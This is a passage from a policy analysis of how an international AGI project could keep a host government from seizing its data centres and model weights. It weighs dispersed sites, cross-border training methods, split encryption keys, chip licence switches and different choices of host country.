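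The draft doesn't divide the second half among the other eight founders, so it could all go to one of them. Its list of major decisions also leaves out siting, so the United States could probably choose the foreign sites alone with its 52% of the votes.

Bostrom's proposal concerns a company rather than an intergovernmental project. The company would keep a significant portion of its data centres abroad, as far as security allowed, and might also keep some of its intellectual property there, such as model weights. He expects a government to be less tempted to confiscate the company if it knows it would not get important overseas assets. If the United States broke its promises anyway, other governments could seize the data centres on their own territory as a last resort.

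Spreading the chips across countries lowers G in the seizure formula, because the host would seize fewer of them. It also raises K, because the other members keep a base from which they can retaliate and continue training models.

Bostrom's last resort is hard to reconcile with immunities, though. If Germany had promised never to enter the project's data centre, its police would break that promise by taking over the site, even if the United States had just seized another one. The founding treaty could suspend a site's immunity after a seizure elsewhere, but someone independent would have to confirm that the seizure had happened, because otherwise any host could use the clause as an excuse to take over its own site.

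Spreading data centres across countries also achieves little if staff in one country can control them all. Engineers in California may be able to copy files from a data centre in Japan, or shut it down, remotely. A US government that took over their company would gain the same power. To prevent this, each foreign site would need its own administrators, passwords and training code, and a way to cut its connection to the others within minutes.

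### How the odds change

Suppose a project's only host has a 2% chance of seizing it each year. If the members instead divide the chips equally among five hosts, each has the same 2% chance of seizing the site in its territory. Assuming the hosts decide independently, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6% a year. Over a decade it is 64%, compared with 18% for a single host.

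The expected loss stays at 2% of the chips a year, because each of the five hosts has a 2% annual chance of taking a fifth of them (5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.02). But a single seizure now takes a fifth of the project's chips instead of all of them. The project would lose a majority only if at least three hosts seized their sites, and the chance of that in any one year is about 1 in 13,000.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one seizure a year | Expected share of chips lost a year | Most that one host can take |
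|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Three equal hosts | 5.9% | 2% | 33% |
| Five equal hosts | 9.6% | 2% | 20% |
| United States with half, eight others sharing the rest equally | 16.6% | 2% | 50% |

The last row is a version of MacAskill's plan. It has the highest chance of a seizure, and the United States could still take half of the chips. Losing half is much worse than losing a fifth. Suppose a host seizes its site midway through a 100-day training run, and both sides have the saved weights and the code. A host with a fifth of the chips would need another 250 days to finish, while the other members would need about 63. A host with half would need another 100 days, the same as the other members. The United States could also add chips from outside the project, so it would probably finish first.

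The estimate of 1 in 13,000 is too low, because the hosts would react to one another. Suppose that after a first seizure, each of the other four hosts has a 50% chance of seizing its own site. The chance of losing a majority of the chips rises to about 6.6% a year, and the expected loss rises to nearly 6%, three times the loss with a single host. Some of the later seizures might be retaliation on the project's behalf, as Bostrom imagines, but the members would have trouble telling which at the time.

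The example also understates the benefit of dispersion, because it keeps each host's yearly risk of seizure at 2% even though each host has less to gain. That risk would have to fall to about 0.4% for five hosts to be no more likely than one to produce a seizure. This is plausible if the host mainly wants chips. It is much less plausible if the host wants the model and every site stores the full weights, because any of the five could then take the whole model. If each host's risk stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one government taking the model would be 9.6% a year, compared with 2% for a single host. If only two of the five sites stored the weights, it would be about 4%.

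### Can distant sites train one model together?

Whether a project can keep the weights at only a few sites depends partly on how it trains the model. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands of them. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that in ordinary training no step is complete until every chip has finished its part, so one slow or broken device stalls the whole run. If the chips were in five countries, any host could stop the run by cutting the power to its own site.

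The simplest way to use several sites is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model. Each site processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results, update all the copies in the same way and start the next batch. Each exchange involves roughly as many numbers as the model has weights.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Processing each batch would take about five seconds, so the exchange between sites would have to take less than a quarter of a second per batch to add no more than five days to a 100-day run.

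A signal would cross the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds, so distance would not be the main obstacle. But for a model with 72 trillion weights, the network would need to carry 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) a second between neighbouring sites. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Those sites are all in one country and on one landmass. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, has a thirtieth of the capacity they would need. Even if a project could use all of MAREA, each exchange would take nearly six seconds, which could more than double the length of the run. European hosts could connect their sites over land, as in Epoch AI's example. A project that included Europe, Japan and the United States would need many more undersea cables or a method that sends less data.

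Companies have already used ordinary training methods across sites hundreds of kilometres apart. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96% of the efficiency of a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that work on one job. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, but one company owns both and they are in the same country.

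The best-known method for sending less data is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges anything. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about 500 times less data, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. Rounding the numbers they send can reduce the data further.

The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is like dividing the available compute by 1.5. A project would need 50% more chips to make up for it.

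A newer version from Google also lets training continue when a site drops out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how each site trains at its own speed and sends its changes, one piece of the model at a time, to a central synchroniser. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, the synchroniser merges their changes and sends back an updated piece. It leaves out any late or offline site, which can rejoin later.

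*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The connections between the regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the capacity needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. In real tests, Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks when trained with this method and 64.4% when trained with the ordinary one.

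A joint project would benefit greatly from this method, since no host could stop a training run just by switching off its site. But Google designed the method to cope with broken chips rather than hostile governments. A host could stay connected and send changes that damaged the model or gave it hidden behaviour. The synchroniser also has to be in some country, so the project would want a backup in another.

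The bigger drawback for a joint project is that every site trains a full copy of the model. This lets the other members carry on after a seizure, but it also gives the host nearly up-to-date weights.

Another approach, model parallelism, divides the weights among the sites. Pluralis Research has used it to train a model with 8 billion weights over the internet. If a project used it, a host that seized one site would get only part of the model. But to continue, the other sites would need a backup of that part, stored somewhere the host couldn't reach. Model parallelism also requires the sites to exchange intermediate results throughout the training run.

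The largest training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, was trained by about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, according to *ImportAI 449*. Its performance would have been respectable in 2023 or 2024. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4.

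That gap is due more to the participants' budgets than to the methods. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that small developers will gather enough chips this decade. A group of governments with a few very large sites and their own cables would find it easier than 20 small participants. They could probably train a frontier model together if they accepted some loss of efficiency, from a few per cent on very fast connections to perhaps a third on slow ones. There is no well-known public example of a frontier-scale training run across national borders, so the first project to try one would take a technical risk as well as a political one.

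### Running the finished model

A finished model is much easier to spread. Each site can answer users' questions on its own, so the others keep working if a host seizes one. Sites near users also respond faster. But a site that works on its own needs the full weights, at least while the model is running.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the results. This work is fairly easy to spread across sites because most of the computing goes into the attempts, which can come from a version of the model a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or clusters for one such run. But sites that generate attempts independently still need a recent copy of the model.

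A project could keep its newest model at two or three sites and run older or smaller ones elsewhere. A host that seized one of the other sites would then get chips and a model that rivals could already match. But a government that had paid its full share might resent having only an older or smaller model on its territory.

Even a single site could be very useful to a host that had the model's weights. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta data centre could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A host with one such site could run the stolen model, adapt it for military use or train smaller models.

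However, the host would soon need new chips to keep up. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a host that seized the world's largest site and added no chips would, two years later, have less than a tenth of the computing power of the new largest site.

### Where the data centres are

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a think-tank paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Australia and South Korea, both founding members in MacAskill's plan, had no publicly known major AI sites in operation.

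The project would therefore have to build much of its foreign half from scratch, and some countries build faster than others.

| Country | Estimated months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians for large developers, based on finished and announced projects. They exclude early planning, the time a site needs to reach full capacity, and the effects of the war in the Gulf. Connecting to the electricity grid causes many of the delays. In the Netherlands, another of MacAskill's founding countries, a new data centre can wait up to ten years for a connection, though some developers install their own gas turbines in the meantime.

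These differences matter for security. If a project approved sites in the United States, Britain, South Korea and Germany on the same day, the American site would be the only one running for ten months, and all four would be open only after three and a half years. Even under a treaty that required an equal split, the United States could have every working chip at first, much as it would have had the existing nuclear plants under the 1946 plan.

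The members could forbid the American site to run more chips than all the others combined, but it might then have to wait for the others to be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre roughly $550 million, or about 5.5% of its lifetime value. The members might well accept that cost for a safer start. But the estimate is for a commercial data centre and doesn't account for the risk that a rival reaches AGI during the delay. The project could shorten the delay by renting existing data centres in other member countries, although few of them are large enough.

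### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East in response to a US military operation. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

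No host seized anything, but the strikes show that spreading sites among neighbouring countries gives little protection if one regional war can reach them all. The strikes also made it more expensive to build in the Gulf. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their financial model, the Emirates ranked first of ten countries for a new data centre before they accounted for the war, but a long war would push it down to sixth.

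The Gulf attacks also make it easier to imagine a project's members responding to a seizure with the strikes on data centres that MacAskill mentions. Attackers can stop a large data centre without destroying its chips by hitting its cooling equipment, transformers or generators. Still, allies would be very reluctant to bomb one another, and destroying the building would not affect a copy of the weights that the host had already moved. The threat of a strike would deter a host most if it had no other large group of chips on which to run the model.

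### How many hosts?

Brookings lists four risks that the United States takes when it puts frontier AI data centres abroad. Spies or insiders might steal the weights or sabotage the site. The host government, even if it is a close ally, may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site operates. The host also gains leverage in later disputes, because moving a data centre is expensive. Someone might also attack the site, and no agreement with the host can rule that out. Brookings doesn't think these risks necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable, and suggests deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions.

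Each member of a joint project would face these risks at every site except its own. Thieves could also choose the weakest site. If each site that stored the weights had a 1% chance of losing them to outside thieves every year, the chance that at least one of five sites would lose them would be nearly 5% a year. Each site would need guards, reliable staff and protection from hacking, and people with those skills are scarce.

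Adding hosts also lets more governments demand favours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. If a project split its chips equally among five hosts, each would have similar leverage over its partners. If one host used that leverage to get extra computing time, the other four might ask for the same.

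Spare capacity would weaken such threats, and it costs less when there are more sites. With two equal sites, each must be able to do all the work alone, so the project needs twice as many chips as it would without spare capacity. With three equal sites it needs 50% more, and with five it needs 25% more. The board could then refuse a host's demand and continue without that host's site, provided that the training method still works after losing a site.

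Splitting the chips equally among three hosts would be enough to stop any one of them from taking a majority. Five hosts would reduce the largest possible loss from a third to a fifth and make spare capacity cheaper. That is probably worth the trouble if the project can keep the newest weights at two or three of the sites, but if all five need a full copy of the weights, three hosts may be safer. Beyond five, the benefits shrink quickly. Going from nine hosts to ten would lower the largest possible loss from 11% to 10%, and the project would have to guard another building and satisfy another government.

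## Could shared keys and shut-off switches make a seized site useless?

MacAskill relies on two technical safeguards to discourage an American takeover of the project's data centres. Shut-off switches would let outside parties disable a site's chips remotely. Encryption would make the weights unreadable without a key that the founding members share. If both worked, a host that seized the site couldn't use the chips or read the weights.

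### How to split a key

A single person with an encryption key could lose it, sell it or hand it over under arrest. A threshold key scheme avoids this by splitting the key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can use it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests the best-known method, Shamir's secret sharing, in a footnote.

Suppose the key is 42, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. The three people receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. If the first and third compare shares, they see that the line rises by 10 in two steps. Its slope is therefore 5, and going back one step from 47 gives 42. Someone who knows only one point can draw a line through it in any direction, so the key could still be any number. (Real systems use remainders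 after division by a large prime number, which ensures that one share gives no hint at all.)

If three people had to agree, the line would become a parabola, which takes three points to determine. *NOMAI* (2026), a paper on joint training with private weights, describes the general form, where the secret is the value of a random polynomial at zero. If six people had to agree, the highest power in the polynomial would be x⁵.

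The members would split the encryption key rather than the weights, because each share in Shamir's method is as large as the secret. Each member's share of a two-terabyte model would take up two terabytes. The project could then keep encrypted backups of the weights in every member country, and a government that seized one could not read it.

### Six of nine

Under MacAskill's plan, two-thirds of the nine founding members, or six, must agree to decrypt the weights. The United States has 52% of the votes but only one of the nine key shares. Together with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand it has five, so the English-speaking founders would still need one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Any four members can block decryption by withholding their shares.

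This arrangement doesn't match the plan's voting rules. Releasing the weights takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States can veto it, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model without American consent. The United States might demand that decryption always require its share. That would protect its veto, but after an American seizure it would lock the other members out of their own backups. They should probably refuse, and rely on the treaty to stop six of them from misusing their shares.

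### Chips that stop unless told to continue

A host that controls a building can disconnect it from the network, so a command to switch off the chips might never arrive. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, addresses this problem with a "deadman's switch", which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run.

In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls with every operation the chip performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next request has a different number. Petrie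 estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip.

After a raid, the other members would only have to stop signing licences. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a host that moved the chips to another building would need new licences to use them. If the members recovered the site, they could restart the chips, whereas the centrifuges in Forden and Thomson's proposal would have destroyed themselves.

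A host could still use the chips until their last licence expired. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. A host that seized the site just after a weekly renewal could use the chips for up to seven days, which is long enough to do a lot of work with a finished model. The project could switch to daily licences once it had trained a particularly valuable model, but network failures would then interrupt work more often.

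### How many governments should have to agree?

MacAskill would give the leaders of all founding members access to the switches, but he doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. Bostrom mentions an "n-out-of-m" mechanism, in which a set number of parties must agree to disable AI hardware.

Any rule for using the switch has to balance the risk of needless shut-offs against the risk that nobody shuts the site down in a real raid. Suppose that each of nine leaders has a 1% chance a year of using the switch without good reason. In a real raid, each of the eight leaders outside the host country has an 80% chance of acting within an hour. If they all decide independently, the results are as follows.

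| Leaders needed to shut off a site | Chance of a wrongful shut-off in a year | Chance of a shut-off within an hour of a raid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.6% | Over 99.99% |
| Three | About 1 in 12,000 | 99.9% |
| Six | Practically zero | 80% |

Requiring three signatures looks much better here than requiring one or six, but real governments wouldn't decide independently. In the first hour of a raid, they would all be waiting for the same facts, and most would want to know what the others were doing. The chance of getting six signatures in time could easily be below 80%.

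Licences avoid some of this delay because the chips stop if the members do nothing. The more signatures each renewal requires, the fewer members it takes to stop the project. If six of nine members must sign, any four can stop it by refusing. If seven must sign, any three can stop it, and if all nine must sign, any one can.

Requiring more signatures makes accidental stoppages more likely. If each of nine members has a 5% chance of missing a weekly renewal, a rule requiring all nine signatures would fail in 37% of weeks. Requiring seven would cause a failure about once every two years, and requiring six about once every thirty years. In practice, computers in each capital would sign automatically until an official told them to stop.

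*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests the opposite arrangement for agreements among major powers. A licence from any one of several states would be enough to keep chips running, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it would be useless against a seizure by one of those states, because the host could license the chips it had taken.

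Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept switches in other leaders' hands. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. Members would be less likely to do this carelessly, because they would be destroying their own property. If nine members owned equal shares of the €13 billion of chips in the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 design, each would lose about €1.4 billion by destroying its share. But if the United States owned half of the chips, it would still have that half after a seizure, even if the other members destroyed theirs.

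### What the host could still do

Chips can't practically run a frontier model while its weights are encrypted, so the weights have to be readable inside them. The usual protection is confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a program and its data even from the machine's operator. Before a chip receives the decryption key, it proves through attestation that it is genuine and in the expected condition. Six members could therefore approve one model for use on particular chips at one site without the key ever reaching the site's staff.

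Physical protection works better for the chips than for the weights. A host would have to unlock tens of thousands of chips to use a whole data centre, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that even a well-equipped state couldn't scale physical attacks to thousands of chips. But the host would need to succeed only once to obtain the weights, because a single rack of 72 chips can hold a whole two-terabyte model, with about 28 gigabytes on each chip.

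Ansari recommends "tamper-evident" hardware, which, like IAEA seals, shows inspectors afterwards that someone has interfered with it. That would help against a host that cheats in secret. But in an open raid, the other members already know what has happened, and they need hardware whose protections keep working even when the host government has sole control of the building.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method that might avoid storing the full weights anywhere. Several participants each train and run one part of the model, and the system keeps changing the parts so that those from different times don't fit together. According to the paper's analysis, reassembling a working model from mismatched parts would cost about as much as training one from scratch. A host that seized one site would get only a fragment. But the sites would have to stay in constant contact, and the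 remaining sites would need a protected backup of the seized part to continue.

A host might not need to read the weights to benefit from a seizure. If it took over the control room while the model was running, it could order the staff to run the government's queries until the licences expired. The staff also know how they trained the model, and encryption can't protect that knowledge. The United States would have plenty of chips outside the project, so it could use what the staff know to train a replacement. The safeguards might delay it by months, during which the other members would have the better model.

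Even an imperfect lock can deter a host that isn't sure it can open it. In the earlier example, a patient host could seize a model worth 150 but lose 40 to retaliation, or it could cooperate and get 50. It gains from a seizure only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of getting the model to work. If the model were worth 1,500, any chance above 6% would be enough, so the lock has to be closer to perfect when the model is more decisive.

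### How mature is the hardware?

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI chips on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The following ratings are the most relevant to a seizure.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
| Enclosures that wipe secrets when someone tampers with them | Requires research and development |
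| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

The last of these is closest to what MacAskill wants. Nobody has built a prototype, according to Ansari, and open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them doesn't answer.

Confidential computing is much further along. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation that protects a whole rack of 72 Rubin chips, including the connections between them, at up to 98% of normal speed. One version is meant to keep the company that runs the data centre from seeing the model. The technology has advanced quickly, since Ansari's paper, which relied on earlier work, described it as limited to single chips.

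It is still some way from protecting a frontier training run against a host. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 of these racks, and there is no well-known public test of such a cluster against a government that physically controls it. Ansari points out that commercial systems of this kind generally aren't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They protect customers from a cloud company's staff and from other customers.

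Public tests of mutual secrecy have been small. In a trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions inside a protected environment, where the institute could test the model without seeing its weights and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. The test took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were also public, so a failure would have exposed no secrets.

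*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger system. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. The processor could let a model out only in a form that specific approved devices can decrypt. Opening the enclosure would wipe its secrets and could also disable the chip permanently. The design deliberately includes no way to trigger this response remotely, so that nobody could use it to destroy a distant data centre.

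Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they think reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Cooling is one of the difficulties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that enclosures from other industries would have to be adapted to the shape and heat output of AI chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A joint project could skip most of the second period, because it needs such chips only in its own data centres. If development began now, the first chips might be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that chips already in service would remain unprotected. But if the project's compute doubled every seven months, new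 chips would provide about nine-tenths of it after two years.

Location checks may arrive sooner. In November 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures might go into the annual US defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Such checks would show the project's other members that a host had moved the chips, but wouldn't stop the host from using them.

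All of these protections depend on trusting the company that designs the chips. This is awkward for MacAskill's plan, because Nvidia is American and the United States is the host he worries about most. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting experts from other countries take apart a sample of finished chips. That would help, but members would also need to monitor the factories. A hidden flaw known only to the host would be worse than having no lock, because the other members would be relying on the lock.

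### Lost keys, blackmail and false alarms

A six-of-nine scheme still works if three members lose their shares, but if a fourth share disappeared, nobody could read the encrypted weights again. Each member should therefore keep a spare copy of its share in a second location, and six members should issue a complete new set as soon as anyone reports a loss. Spares give thieves more to steal, but a thief would still need shares from six different members.

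Members could also use the power to stop the project to coerce each other. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the governing authority. If one member could stop the chips, it could demand a larger share of the profits before it let them run again. Under a six-signature rule, four members would have to make the threat together. The host can already threaten to cut off the electricity. The switches would give the other members a comparable threat, which might discourage both sides from carrying theirs out.

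A time limit on pauses would leave members with less to gain from blackmail. Any single member could be allowed to pause a site for two days, after which the chips would restart unless at least two others confirmed that something was wrong. The pause would add only about 2% to a 100-day training run. A member that paused a site without good reason could lose the right to do so for a year.

The project could also exempt some work from the switches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests permanently allowing approved tasks, such as running models that have passed safety checks. Hospitals and companies could then keep using an older model during a dispute. The host could also use that model after a seizure, so the project should choose one that rivals can already match.

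Attackers could cause more damage than a quarrelling member. Petrie warns that anyone who destroyed all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and that anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, a quorum for using the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. The chips' checking circuits are another risk, because their built-in keys and algorithms can't be changed after manufacture. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of security block, so that a weakness in one algorithm wouldn't unlock or disable everything.

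If the members acted against a site by mistake, slowing its chips would do less damage than shutting them off completely. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) describe circuits that slow a chip by restricting its access to memory. In simulations, the only tests so far, cutting some resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They designed the method for AI systems that misbehave, but a project could use it to slow a suspect site while the members investigated.

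Regular drills would show whether these measures worked. Once a month, the members could let the licences expire on one rack, check that it stopped and restart it. Officials could practise recovering a spare share and reaching their counterparts at night. The members should fix any failure quickly and keep the details from the host, because a host that knew the switches didn't work would have no reason to fear them.

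The host may also want its own shut-off switch. In July 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill that would require AI companies to have one and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A host with that power could stop a dangerous model, but it could also threaten to stop a safe one unless the board met its demands.

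## Which country should host, and what powers should it keep?

Locks and shut-off switches matter most when the host wants the model and has the means to use it. Members need these safeguards less if they choose a host with less to gain from a seizure, but such a host may be bad at protecting the site from others.

| Arrangement | Motive to seize | Ability to use what it seizes | Ability to defend the site | Political feasibility |
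|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States as main host | Low while it wins votes, high if its partners block it | Very high | High | Makes American membership more likely, but the others must accept its dominance |
| Small neutral state | A large possible gain, but heavy losses from retaliation | Good at first, then falling as the chips age | Low | Attractive to mid-sized countries, hard to sell to Washington |
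| Site shared by two states | Lower, if each can take only half | Low, if neither half works alone | Depends on the pair | Needs two willing neighbours |
| Company with shareholders worldwide | Like its home country's, less whatever influential shareholders would lose | Same as its home country's | Same as its home country's | High, because such companies already exist |

### The United States, a small state or a shared border

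The United States could use nearly everything it seized. It has most of the world's AI compute and many of the leading researchers, so it could keep improving a model after the project's foreign staff left. MacAskill accepts this risk in his Forethought note because he thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is American domination anyway. If he is right, a seizure would harm the other founders less than it seems. But they would still have paid for part of the model and given up frontier training of their own. That would be a serious sacrifice for Japan or Germany, while New Zealand, which has no frontier programme, would risk little more than its money.

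A small host could gain a great deal from a seizure, even if its neutrality makes it look safer. CERN's founders chose Switzerland partly for its neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. But a small country that seized an AI project would get the chips along with the weights, so it could run the model immediately, and a decisive model would change that country's place in the world far more than America's.

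Dependence on other countries for trade, chips and sometimes electricity restrains a small host. In the earlier formula, a patient host gets 50 from cooperating and loses 40 to retaliation, so it would gain by seizing a model worth 150. If it would lose 100 to retaliation, it would gain nothing by seizing the same model.

Others can exploit that dependence too. A neighbour could threaten the host's trade unless the project delayed a training run, or a chip-making country could demand early access to the model in return for the next shipment. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how little a willing host may be able to do about such pressure. Switzerland may need the EU's goodwill to take part in advanced AI. An expert quoted by Swissinfo thought closer cooperation with the EU would secure Swiss access to essential semiconductors and European computing centres, but the EU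 already excludes non-members from some strategic projects. Switzerland is not among the seven countries that launched EFAI in December 2026. Nobody has coerced Switzerland here, but a host in that position would find it hard to refuse its neighbours.

A small state would also struggle to stop drones like those that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Such a state is probably a better place for the project's headquarters, its tribunal and an encrypted backup than for its main data centre.

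CERN's site lies across the border between France and Switzerland. Under the two countries' 1965 convention, published by the Swiss Federal Council, each country's authorities may normally act only on their own side. In an urgent criminal case, police may cross the border to arrest a suspect or collect evidence, but they must hand the suspect or evidence over to the other country's officers. The Swiss government could not seize the whole site without breaking its promises to France as well as to CERN.

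CERN is also protected because its largest accelerator crosses the border, so neither host could run it with only its own part. Half of an AI cluster would still work, but the project could gain similar protection by dividing the model's weights between chips on the two sides of the border. This is difficult for sites on different continents, but two halls a few hundred metres apart could exchange data almost as quickly as two halls in one country. A host that seized its own half would then get half the chips and a fragment of the model.

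Splitting the site across a border protects it only if the host is unwilling to cross or the neighbour can resist, because the other half would be a short walk away. If the site straddled the border between the United States and Canada, the United States would have to invade Canada to seize all of it. American officials would find an invasion much harder to justify than a national-security order, though Canada probably couldn't stop them.

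With two hosts, each would also have something to lose. The French government estimated that CERN brings France about €500 million a year, three to four times France's contribution to CERN's budget, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord sous forme d’échange de lettres* (2018).

### Bostrom's company

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. His most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares trade on a stock exchange. It could be a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public mission as well as profit. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. Ideally, charities would own a significant portion too. The US government could help the company stay ahead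 by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and letting it buy those competitors.

In Bostrom's illustration of shares with unequal votes, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but the other two might be only for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but such large differences make it difficult to spread the votes. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, the owners of class C would cast 91% of the votes. A host that wanted control would need to pressure only those few people.

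The host would pledge not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes, and its leaders would repeat the pledge from time to time. Bostrom prefers promises written into laws and treaties, but he thinks informal ones are better than nothing.

The host would keep its power to regulate. It could vet technical staff, block products it considered unsafe and halt work on more advanced models until the company met its safety and security standards. The company could refuse to build something the government wanted, so a risky step would need the consent of both. Bostrom thinks this double veto could make extreme concentration of power less likely than in a government project.

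The plan's biggest advantage is speed, because companies, stock markets and property law already exist, whereas governments could spend years negotiating a treaty. Bostrom also argues that established property rights may be more reliable than a new system invented for AGI. The historical record supports him for ordinary businesses, since host states seized few foreign-owned firms even when expropriation was at its peak. But they may be more tempted to seize AGI companies.

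The power to regulate is also hard to separate from the power to take over. If the host can halt the company's work until it meets security standards, it can write standards that require early access to every model. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He suggests that the government might then need regular meetings with the company, representatives inside it or even a formal partnership. He recognises that shareholders would then need extra safeguards. Officials already working inside the company would find it much easier to take control.

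Shareholders would own a claim on profits, but they might never get the technology. Bostrom thinks the United States might stop the company from selling its best models abroad. Foreign shareholders would then be in much the same position as Iran, which kept its stake in Eurodif but got no uranium. Their votes would also depend on the host's courts. A Dutch court took away nearly all of Wingtech's votes in Nexperia while leaving it as the owner. Unlike CERN's premises, an ordinary company's offices are not inviolable, so police with a warrant could enter them.

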